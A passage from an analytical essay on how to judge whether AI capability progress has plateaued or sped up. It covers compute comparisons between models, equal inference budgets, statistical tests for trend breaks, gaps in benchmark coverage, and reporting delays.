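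Another list from Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵, a factor of only 1.7. Epoch seems to have inferred both figures from the models' benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The figures can't show whether the extra compute brought a normal return, because the method assumes that it did. If the extra compute had produced almost no improvement, the low scores would have led to a low estimate of compute, and the return would still have looked normal.

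xAI's Grok models provide a pair with better compute estimates. Epoch AI gives 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Grok-2 and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3, a factor of 15. Their ECI scores were 130.8 and 139.1, so the return was about 7 points per tenfold increase. This is close to the central estimate for GPT-4.5, and both lie between the two Llama figures.

The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o is imperfect because post-training changed too. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* describes traditional methods similar to GPT-4o's, combined with new supervision techniques. OpenAI also used data derived from smaller models and improved the architecture and the training algorithm, so some of the 8 points probably came from sources other than scale. Two months later, GPT-4.1 matched GPT-4.5 on the ECI at a small fraction of the price, which suggests that a better training recipe may have raised the score about as much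 as the larger run did.

Other differences could have made GPT-4.5 look worse than expected for its scale. The Decoder points out that the model's knowledge cutoff was October 2023, and that developers had since become much better at producing synthetic training data.

GPT-4.5's scores are therefore poor evidence that more pretraining had stopped improving models, but they don't establish that it was still improving them at the same rate. They do suggest that reasoning training was a more efficient use of compute. Starting from GPT-4o, reasoning training apparently added about 13 points for at most 30% more compute, while the much larger pretraining run added about 8.

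GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and scored 150.0. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that because GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less pretraining compute, pretraining scale no longer determines frontier capability. But GPT-5 also had much more post-training. Supporting the claim would require comparing GPT-5 with a model that has GPT-4.5's pretraining and GPT-5's post-training, and OpenAI has not released such a model.

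Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) offers another explanation for OpenAI's choice. Applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, data and time than the company could spare while competing with other developers. Epoch AI adds that a larger model can generate training data for a smaller one, which then benefits from pretraining compute that isn't counted in its total.

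### Testing base models directly

Testing models before post-training avoids having to match their post-training, but how informative the results are depends on the subject. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, compared base models with the best post-trained ones. They collected scores from about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated the score that 98% of post-trained models do not exceed and called it the capability boundary.

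Base models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam that depends heavily on knowledge, but far below it on hard mathematics problems and a test of following instructions. Base models with more compute also sometimes scored lower than those with less, while the boundary rarely dropped in this way. Flat scores for base models on a mathematics test may therefore be weak evidence of what those models could do after post-training.

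Pretraining loss avoids some of this trouble, as the chess results suggest, but analysts can compare it only between models tested on the same text in comparable units. Both approaches also require access to the base model, which developers of the best models rarely give. Even a published base model may have had more than ordinary pretraining, because many developers now add mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses narrower or higher-quality data. In the experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems, with the same total compute.

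### Equal inference budgets

Models also need the same chance to think and retry. The UK's AI Security Institute studied this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The main experiment tested three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 series, with the same scaffold, prompts and token limits. Models could submit many answers to each task, and in half the runs they were told whether each one was right.

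Raising the limit from the usual published level helped greatly on some tests and hardly at all on others:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
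| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at lower token limits, while the later ones generally kept gaining. A fixed limit can therefore produce a false plateau. If an old model scores 30% with 1 million tokens and 32% with 10 million, and a new one scores 33% and 48% at the same limits, progress is 3 points at the lower limit and 16 at the higher one. The FrontierMath result is only suggestive because McFadyen and colleagues used just 12 of the benchmark's problems.

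Feedback affects scores, as does length. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when models learned whether their answers were right, but 9.3 when they did not. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. This is more generous than ordinary use, where users may not know which answer to keep. Scores under these rules can't go on the same chart as single-attempt scores.

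The models also need access to the same tools, since a model that can run Python code can check calculations that another has to do in text. A test without tools can also miss recent gains. WeirdML V2, on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, gives models five attempts at writing a program but no external tools.

Equal budgets can mean several things, including equal tokens and equal spending. According to the notes in *GPT 4.5*, a million output tokens cost $150 from GPT-4.5 and $15 from GPT-4o. The same number of tokens therefore costs about ten times as much with GPT-4.5, and with equal spending GPT-4o could write about ten answers for each one from GPT-4.5. A developer comparing what the two models can do might match tokens, while a customer comparing value would match cost.

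### When rising scores hide falling returns to pretraining

Better post-training can also keep scores rising while each increase in pretraining adds less. Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimated that the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead. Someone who saw only the mathematics scores might credit larger models with progress that needed no increase in size. The gains at a fixed size may reflect better post-training, but newer models may also have had more or better pretraining data.

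Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. These methods also added little to total compute at first, because most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. If pretraining takes 100 units and post-training 1, a tenfold increase in post-training raises the total only from 101 units to 110. The next tenfold increase raises it to 200. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, so it could stop being a small share of total compute in less than a year.

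Epoch AI's index of the best reasoning models rose almost linearly from September 2024 to June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5. This is evidence against a general plateau, but not evidence about pretraining. Epoch AI notes that developers increased inference compute, used more reinforcement learning and introduced step-by-step reasoning within the same few months, so we can't separate their effects by looking at when the gains occurred.

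Shen and colleagues' chess experiments show how models can keep improving while more pretraining becomes less valuable relative to reinforcement learning. As the compute budget for a 20-million-parameter model grew, the share that had to go to reinforcement learning to get the best score rose from 5% to 32%. Single-attempt scores kept rising throughout. But when models had 16 attempts at each puzzle, reinforcement learning added little to the larger ones, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. The return to pretraining therefore depended on whether the test counted one attempt or the best of 16, even though the researchers controlled every stage of training.

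## Testing a series of scores for a change of pace

Even on a sound test with comparable models, gains vary from one model to the next, and an observer can easily mistake this variation for a change of pace. In Epoch AI's ECI data, the record rose by 3.2 points in 49 days when GPT-5.5 Pro came out in April 2026, and by 0.8 points in the next 47 days, when Claude Fable 5 came out. These are annual rates of 24 points and then 6. But over the 21 months to June 2026, the reasoning models' records followed a straight line rising 14 points a year, and both models were within two points of it.

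To test whether the pace has changed, an analyst first chooses which AI models to include. The analyst then fits a constant-pace trend and some alternatives, compares how well they predict scores left out of the fitting, and checks whether the result depends on any single AI model.

### Choosing which models to count

For its April 2026 study of whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways, each with its own weakness:

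| Series | What it contains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setting models | Every model that beat all earlier ones | Favours lucky scores and ignores models that fall short |
| Named releases | Main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Depends on how companies name their models |
| Daily best | The highest score so far, for every day | Moves only when someone releases a better model |
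| Interpolated daily best | A straight line from each record to the next | Assumes steady progress between releases |

A series that includes only record scores can rise by luck when ability is flat, so a complete halt can look like slow progress. Suppose ten equally good models come out in a year, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. On average, about two of the later models will set a new record by chance, and the record will end the year 2.3 points above where it began.

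A record-only series also leaves out useful evidence. Between 9 June and 13 August 2026, no model in Epoch AI's table beat Claude Fable 5, so the series gained no entries in nine weeks. But new models still improved on their predecessors. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.4 points more than GPT-5.5, and Claude Opus 5 scored 3.9 points more than Opus 4.8.

Uneven release dates distort the slope between neighbouring records. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat OpenAI's o1 by 2.0 points after 104 days, a pace of 7 points a year. OpenAI's o3 added 2.4 points only 16 days later, a pace of 55 points a year. Over both steps, the pace was an ordinary 13 points a year. Fits that weight every model equally have a related problem, because a burst of releases influences the line more than a quiet period of the same length.

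More frequent releases can also make progress look faster. If ability grows by 14 points a year and developers release a model every six months, the best available model is on average three months, or 3.5 points, behind what developers could release. With monthly releases, it is only 0.6 points behind. If developers switched from six-monthly to monthly releases within a year, the average daily best would gain an extra 2.9 points, and a true pace of 14 points a year would look like 17. Lewis gives an extreme example in which a company can release a much stronger model either all at once or as a hundred small upgrades. A chart that counted new records would show one step in the first case and a burst of progress in the second.

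Interpolating between records reduces this problem, but a daily series creates another because it turns seven records in a year into 365 values without adding information. An analyst who treated those values as independent would get a standard error about seven times too small.

### Comparing a straight line with its rivals

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past scores better, so a better fit is poor evidence that the pace has changed. Suppose four models, released at equal intervals, score 100, 101.5, 104 and 107.5. A quadratic curve passes through all four points exactly, while the best straight line misses each by half a point. If the next two models score 110 and 112.5, the line again misses each by half a point, but the curve predicts 112 and 117.5, missing by 2 and 5 points.

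Epoch AI therefore judged its candidates by their predictions. There were eight:

- a single straight line
- separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a line that could change slope once
- five curves that bend upwards, the steepest of which reaches infinity on a finite date.

Epoch AI fitted each candidate to the early data, measured its errors on later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main measure was the typical error in predictions up to six months ahead, a period chosen beforehand.

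In the last step, Epoch AI dropped one model at a time, or a tenth of the days in a daily series, to see whether a different candidate came out best. It kept any candidate that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. It describes this as an approximate check, not a formal test.

These candidates are better suited to finding acceleration than to finding a plateau. Epoch AI did not allow any of the five curves to bend downwards, so only the candidates made of two lines could represent a slowdown. An analyst testing a plateau claim should add curves that flatten gradually.

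### Why searching for a break finds too many

An analyst who knows in advance when the pace might have changed can run one test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Searching for the date raises that risk, because the search picks the date where chance differences are largest. With five independent dates, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 23%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so trying thousands of them raises the risk above 5%, but by less than if they were independent.

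Short segments make the problem worse. If records come every two months with errors of 1.5 points, a slope fitted to three records has a standard error of 6.4 points a year. A steady pace of 14 points a year could easily look like 8 or 20, and a search that allows short segments will often find an apparent doubling of the pace.

Ho and colleagues measured this risk with simulated data. They generated models whose ability rose steadily and then faster, and benchmarks whose difficulty rose steadily. Each model received scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. They then estimated the models' abilities from the scores alone and fitted a line with one break to the best models' abilities. They reported an acceleration if the ratio of the two slopes passed a threshold.

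With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months if all models sped up. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. When every model sped up, detection was 27% faster than when only a quarter did.

When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. At the average rate, if one period in five contained a real acceleration and the method caught every one, about 60% of the accelerations it reported would still be false. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend using it only to flag possible accelerations for further study.

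On real data, the same method found that progress sped up around April 2024 by a factor of 1.95, just below the threshold of 2. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 reduced the factor to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024.

Developers use this kind of fit too. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two lines to its own version of the index, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks.

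### Epoch AI's readings of the ECI

Epoch AI has published two estimates of when and by how much the ECI trend changed:

| Method | Data | Earlier pace | Later pace | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines that must meet | 17 records, December 2021 to December 2025 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | April 2024 |
| Separate lines by type of model | 23 records, March 2023 to June 2026 | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | First reasoning models, September 2024 |

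Epoch AI fitted two lines that must meet at the break, tried 5,000 possible break dates, and kept the one with the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. It reports a speed-up of 90%, although the two slopes imply 85%. The 90% interval for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The evidence for an acceleration is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size or date.

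Epoch AI also compared the broken line with a single straight line using AIC, a measure of fit that includes a penalty for each adjustable parameter. The broken line did better, with an evidence ratio of 13.5 to 1. But AIC favours complicated models too much when data are scarce, and the usual correction for 17 data points cuts the ratio to about 4 to 1. The corrected ratio still counts the break date as one ordinary parameter, which understates how much searching for the best date improves the fit. Epoch AI did not compare the broken line with a smooth curve in this analysis.

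The two estimates may disagree about the date because only one method forces its lines to meet. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for the others, or about nine months of progress at the older pace. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in February 2024. A method that forces its lines to meet can put the bend months before a sudden jump, so the April date does not show that anything changed in April.

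The split by model type has a different weakness. Epoch AI chose it after reasoning models had proved successful, so the analysts knew which models to put on the steeper line. Someone forecasting in early 2024 would not have known that such models were coming.

### Acceleration on three measures but not on WeirdML V2

The April 2026 study applied the eight candidates to the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of several mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2. Epoch AI used the logarithm of time horizons, so a straight line meant a constant doubling time.

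Progress had sped up on the first three measures. The best candidate across them was the pair of separate lines, which showed an immediate jump for reasoning models and then progress two to three times as fast as for other models. Several upward-bending curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the study is good evidence that progress sped up but leaves the rate uncertain. All four ways of choosing the data led to similar conclusions.

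On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted scores best. Epoch AI suggests that a lack of recent training for the test's unusual format may explain this. It also warns that the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared. A real acceleration could have gone undetected with so short a baseline.

If the lack of training explains the result, progress sped up mainly on the kinds of task that developers trained for. In that case, the acceleration may be real in mathematics and programming but much weaker elsewhere.

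### Whether the ECI and time horizons corroborate each other

Epoch AI treats faster growth in time horizons as support for its finding on the ECI. It fitted connected line segments to the time-horizon data and found that the pace of growth rose by 40% in October 2024. Ho and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that the doubling time fell from seven months to four during 2024, a 75% increase in the pace of growth.

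Lewis argues that the two measures may share an artifact. Many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024, at about the same time as reasoning models. Lewis found that the new benchmarks' fitted slopes in the ECI were about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. The ECI may now give more weight to what reasoning models do best, which would exaggerate their lead over earlier models.

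METR's suite similarly combines two kinds of task. The easiest quarter are mostly single software actions, while most of the rest take many steps, which magnifies small gains in accuracy per step. Lewis points out that progress in models' raw scores sped up at about the 25% mark, where the short tasks run out. Steady progress in ability could produce this speed-up. METR (2026) acknowledges that the trend in time horizons is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

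WeirdML V2 fits this account because it is a single test, with no join between old and new tasks, and it showed no acceleration. The bend in the mathematics index also looks smaller to Lewis than the bend in the ECI, and the slopes of the index's component tests differ less than those of the ECI's.

But Lewis accepts that the evidence is far from conclusive. The ECI's method is designed to allow for steeper benchmarks, so they could have appeared alongside a real acceleration without distorting it. The older benchmarks may also have shallow slopes only because most of the models tested on them were recent and scored near the maximum. Lewis did not refit the index separately on older and newer benchmarks, expecting the extra noise to hide any change.

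The result on WeirdML V2 can't settle the matter, because Lewis's explanation predicts it, but a lack of targeted training or a short baseline would also produce it. A better test would give models from before and after September 2024 the same broad set of tasks, with room for scores to rise and fall. Until someone does this, the agreement between the ECI and time horizons should count for less than agreement between independent measures. METR later found that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months on new tasks, which shows that progress was fast in 2026, but not whether it sped up in 2024.

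### How long a slowdown takes to detect

The same statistics apply to slowdowns. Suppose the record has been rising by 14 points a year and the pace suddenly halves to 7. New records come every two months, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. This is a little more than the scatter of about 1.2 points in the reasoning models' records around Epoch AI's line. The analyst knows the earlier slope exactly, knows when the change might have happened and fits a new line to the new records alone. The standard error of the new slope is

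standard error = σ / √(Σ(t − m)²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors, t is the date of each record in years and m is the average of those dates. For 80% power with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the difference in slope has to be at least 2.8 standard errors. The difference here is 7 points a year, so the standard error can be no more than 2.5. Five records give 2.8 and six give 2.2, so the analyst needs six. If the first arrives a month after the change, the sixth arrives after 11 months.

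Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change to the assumptions | New records needed | Months after the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 11 |
| Errors of 1.2 points | 5 | 9 |
| Pace falls only to 10 points a year | 8 | 15 |
| Records come every four months after the slowdown | 4 | 13 |
| Earlier slope estimated from an equal number of records | 7 | 13 |
| Old line known exactly, with no jump at the change | 4 | 7 |
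| Pace doubles to 28 points a year | 4 | 7 |

The row with records every four months may be the most realistic, since slower progress usually means fewer records. In the row with the old line known exactly, the analyst compares each new score with the old trend's prediction for that date. This is quicker, but the analyst could mistake a one-off jump or drop in scores for a change of pace. Every row assumes the analyst knows the date of the possible change, and searching for it would take more data.

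A halved pace is harder to detect than a doubled one because, from a starting pace of 14 points a year, halving changes the slope by 7 points a year and doubling changes it by 14. This is partly why Ho and colleagues' simulations detected accelerations so much sooner. Their example also had about 60 simulated models a year, and their rule allowed far more false alarms.

Three months after the pace halves, the true level is only 1.75 points below the old trend, little more than the error in one score. Even an analyst who knew the old trend exactly and could rule out a jump would have only a 23% chance of detecting the change from two new records. A test at that point will therefore probably detect no slowdown, whether or not the pace has halved.

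Three months without a new record is not strong evidence of a halt either. Two of the 12 gaps between reasoning models' records up to June 2026 lasted longer. After Claude Fable 5 set its record of 162.5 in June, Epoch AI's trend line rose to 164.5 by mid-August. But the 90% prediction interval for the next record was wide enough that a model barely above Fable 5 would have been consistent with the old trend until mid-September.

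An analyst can report the range of paces that the data allow, not only whether a test found a slowdown. When a new line is fitted only to two new records two months apart, a measured pace of 14 points a year has a 95% interval of plus or minus 25, which includes both a complete halt and nearly triple the old pace. With six records, the interval is plus or minus 4.2, narrow enough to rule out a pace of 7.

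## Looking for abilities that existing tests do not cover

Even a carefully fitted trend describes only the abilities that the tests require. If models improve at something that none of the tests requires, the trend line stays flat.

### What a short question leaves out

An MMLU question contains everything the model needs, and the model answers with a single letter. It doesn't have to find the right file, run a program, read an error message or decide what to do next. Developers have since trained models to do all of these things, and a model can get much better at them without improving its MMLU score.

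Error recovery shows how large the effect of an untested ability can be. Suppose two models each make a mistake on 5% of steps. The older model never notices its mistakes, while the newer one fixes four out of five of them after a program crashes or a check fails. One-step questions don't provide this feedback, so both models score 95%. On a task that requires 50 correct steps, the older model succeeds 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of the time. The newer model leaves only 1% of steps wrong, so it succeeds 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, of the time.

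Lee gives figures for real models on MMLU and on METR's time horizon:

| Model | MMLU | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 32.4% | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 86.4% | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 88–93% | 40 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 88–93% | 12 hours |

Developers have stopped reporting MMLU scores, so the last two MMLU entries give the range for all frontier models since 2024. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the MMLU score can have risen by at most 5 points, while the time horizon grew 18-fold. The time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is eight times o1's horizon.

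MMLU's ceiling of about 93% accounts for some of this flatness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, provides a better comparison. o3-mini trailed GPT-4o on it despite being far ahead in mathematics, and both scores were far below the maximum. Harder factual questions would have given models more room to improve, but they still would not have measured the gain in reasoning.

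### Tests of professional work and experiment design

OpenAI released GDPval in 2025 to test models on professional work. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote its 1,320 tasks from their own work. The model has to produce something a client or manager might ask for, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet, and other professionals compare it with a human expert's version without knowing which is which. On the 220 public tasks, GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of these comparisons, and GPT-5.2, released four months later, won or tied 70.9%. The standard error of a score near 50% on 220 tasks is about 3.4 points, so chance can't explain a gain of 32 points. But GDPval gives the model full instructions, so it doesn't test whether a model can work out what a client needs.

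*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests whether models can choose good experiments, separately from whether they can code. The tested model describes an experiment in words, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on one Nvidia H100 chip. The tested model then reads the results and designs the next experiment, until it has used 40 hours of chip time. The eight tasks are all in AI research and include choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models.

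Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same coding model and budget. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The main measure is

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needed / chip hours the model needed,

with both hours counted up to the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it needed less than half as much compute as the best expert attempts. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because the tasks are few and results varied greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight, but scoring everyone on the other seven gives nearly the same result. Its runs cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts', including their pay.

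Whether progress on TasteVal has sped up depends on the measure. The compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that. But their final scores, which are not adjusted for how much compute they used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant change of pace.

One possible reason is that experts' scores rise slowly near the end of a run. Suppose each doubling of compute adds only 0.1 to an expert's score, which finishes at 1.0. A model whose score is always 0.1 higher finishes at 1.1 and reaches 1.0 in half the time, for a multiplier of 2. A model that finishes at 1.2 has a multiplier of 4, so small gains in the final score become large gains in the multiplier. A company short of chips would care more about the multiplier, while one that wants the best result would care more about the final score.

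### Abilities that are hard to grade

Tests that a program can grade may also make AI progress look faster than it is if models improve more slowly on tasks where success is hard to check. Kinniment and colleagues looked for this difference in METR's November 2026 update. According to Newsroom America, they asked models to design new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. In another task, models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

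METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Yet METR described recent models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the bar was set below usefulness. The change suggests that models were improving, even though their work was still poor. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

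Models that lead on tests of practical work can also be poor judges of research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which one experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Fable 5 chose the preferred proposal in 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both are among the leading models on general tests of agents. Fable 5 scored 48% at low reasoning effort, so the result also depends on how long a model thinks.

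With 92 pairs, the standard error of a 60% score is about 5 points. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% with 80% power would take about 350 pairs in an unpaired comparison. So if the next few models all score about 60%, that will be weak evidence of a plateau in research judgement.

New tests of judgement also need the earlier checks. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, examined their own pilot of 250 pairs of items ranked by three human experts. The preferred item was listed first so often that always choosing the first item would have scored 95.6%. A word in the filenames also revealed the answer 91.2% of the time. After they randomised the order, all five models they tested scored 100% on the craft categories, which included books and brands, so that part of the test was already saturated and could not measure further progress.

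### Whether hard-to-grade abilities are improving more slowly

A low score on a hard-to-grade task does not show that progress there has slowed. Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four TasteVal tasks, in which the model no longer knew how its work would be scored and received no scores along the way:

| Model | Compute multiplier, normal tasks | Compute multiplier, messy tasks |
|---|---|---|
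| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Removing the scores at least halved both models' multipliers, although with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. Opus 5.0's multiplier was about eight times Opus 4.5's on the normal tasks and about nine times on the messy ones, so on these four tasks the messy version appears to have lowered performance without slowing improvement between the two models.

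Other results give more reason to expect slower growth. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the best human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified used a component that was new to the literature, and neither did the experts' submissions. If further progress depends on new ideas, a slowdown would be hard to predict from a test on which neither humans nor models produce any.

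Data from inside companies cover work that benchmarks leave out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). An average over all the tasks would hide that difference.

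Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work and how fast it is improving. Naam used the ECI to estimate the length of task that models should complete with 80% success, and compared this with OpenAI's internal figures. For the same model, the estimate was 33 times OpenAI's figure. For the best models in September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes.

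The 133-fold gap is probably a large overestimate. Kinniment and colleagues later measured horizons of up to 27 hours, but at 50% success, a much easier standard than 80%. Using METR's curve with b = 0.6, as in the earlier example, a 27-hour horizon at 50% corresponds to 2.7 hours at 80%, which would reduce the gap to about 13-fold.

Impossible tasks could explain most of the remaining gap. If 15% of the tasks employees assign can't be done, a model needs 94% success on the others to reach 80% overall. On the same curve, this cuts the 80% horizon from 2.7 hours to 16 minutes. It cuts the 50% horizon only from 27 hours to 15 hours, so a comparison at 50% is less sensitive to faulty tasks. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests an internal 50% horizon of a little under three hours. This is still far below METR's figure, so real work seems to be harder than METR's suite,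 although the two figures come from different models and tasks.

Naam's claim about pace is more relevant to a plateau. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. If so, some recent benchmark progress may not have carried over to the company's own work. But four months is a short period, and employees may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would make progress look slower than it was. To rule out the effect of harder tasks, OpenAI would have to run its older and newer agents on the same tasks.

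### Mapping tests to the claim

To judge coverage, an analyst lists the abilities that a claim is about and finds a test for each. The analyst then marks which tests could detect a change and which abilities have no test. For the claim that AI's ability to do machine-learning research has plateaued, the list might look like this:

| Ability | Test | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling scientific facts | MMLU, GPQA Diamond | Little among top models, because both are saturated |
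| Writing and debugging code | METR's time-horizon tasks | Gains on tasks a program can check |
| Designing experiments and interpreting results | TasteVal | Large gains, on small tasks with clear scores |
| Judging research proposals | TASTE | Only very large gains |
| Designing evaluations | METR's staff-scored task | Rough changes in quality |
| Choosing which problem to study | Only indirect tests, such as matching ideas to later influential papers | Little |
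| Coordinating with other researchers | None of the tests above | Nothing |

If the claim rests only on flat scores in the first row, the analyst should narrow it to "models' scores on science exams have stopped rising". A claim about research as a whole would need flat results in several of the middle rows, and even those would not settle the question for the last two. The same applies to someone who claims that AI research ability is accelerating because time horizons are growing faster.

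The gaps in such a table partly reflect how developers choose tasks. METR (2026) explains that, like most benchmark developers, it mainly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within one or two years. New tests therefore leave out abilities that models acquired long ago and those that seem much further away. When METR applied its method to tasks that involve seeing and using a computer screen, time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on its software tasks. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is only about two minutes. A chart based on software tasks measures neither ability, so it can't show whether they are catching up.

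Analysts also have to decide how much each ability matters to the claim. A software company may not care whether a model can make coffee, but a company that builds household robots would. An analyst who decides this after seeing the scores can weight the abilities to get the answer they prefer.

### Naming the test in advance

A critic might object that claims about AI progress become impossible to refute if people can appeal to abilities that the tests don't measure. Because no set of tests covers everything, someone who believes in rapid progress can answer any flat score by saying that models have improved at something untested, while someone who doubts it can answer any rising score by saying that the abilities that matter haven't improved.

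Searching for such an ability after the results are in can also produce false alarms, just as searching for a break date does. With ten independent tests and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. An analyst who reports only the test that gave the false alarm makes a chance result look like a hidden gain. The problem is worse if the analyst can also choose among several scoring rules or pairs of models.

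The best safeguard is to write down, before the results exist, the ability, the test, the models to compare, the expected size of the gain and the result that would count against the claim. For example, someone who thinks GPQA Diamond conceals progress on long tasks could predict that the next model will beat the current one by at least 14 points on 200 new tasks that take people more than eight hours. If both models score near 50%, the standard error of the difference is 5 points, so a true gap of 14 points would have an 80% chance of reaching statistical significance. The analyst could also agree that only a confidence interval entirely below 14 points would refute the prediction, so that an inconclusive result is not mistaken for a refutation.

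Naam could turn this argument into a forecast in the same way, by stating how quickly OpenAI's internal horizon should grow over the next six months and what rate would show that benchmarks had been a good guide after all. OpenAI would have to keep the mix of tasks fixed. Otherwise, either side could blame a surprising result on changes in what employees asked the agents to do.

For abilities that no program can grade, the prediction can specify human judges instead. They would use a rubric written beforehand to compare work by older and newer models without knowing which was which. If no one can specify even that kind of test, the ability should stay marked as unknown in the table. An unknown ability is a reason for less confidence in a claim about AI as a whole, but it isn't evidence that models have improved or stalled.

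## Allowing for the delay between a model's creation and its published scores

A good test still gives a misleading picture of the present if its scores arrive late. Four delays separate the end of a model's training from a score that shows how good it is:

| Delay | Effect on a chart of scores |
|---|---|
| From finished training to public release | The strongest models are missing, so the public frontier trails the real one |
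| From release to independent testing | The newest public models have no score, which can leave a flat end |
| From testing to publication | Scores appear when the models are already old, so progress seems to come later than it did |
| From the saturation of one test to the arrival of a harder one | New models have scores, but the test can't tell them apart, which can produce a false plateau |

A delay of constant length shifts a trend line to the right without changing its slope. A slowdown still takes that long to show up, so a six-month delay hides its first six months. The slope is wrong only while the delay is changing:

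apparent pace = true pace × (1 − growth in the delay),

where growth in the delay is the number of years it lengthens per year. Suppose the frontier rises by 14 ECI points a year. If the delay grows from three months to six over a year, its growth is 0.25 and the frontier seems to rise by only 10.5 points. If the delay shrinks from six months to three, the frontier seems to rise by 17.5. A shrinking delay can therefore hide a slowdown. If the true pace had fallen to 11.2 points that year, the chart would still show 14.

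### From finished training to public release

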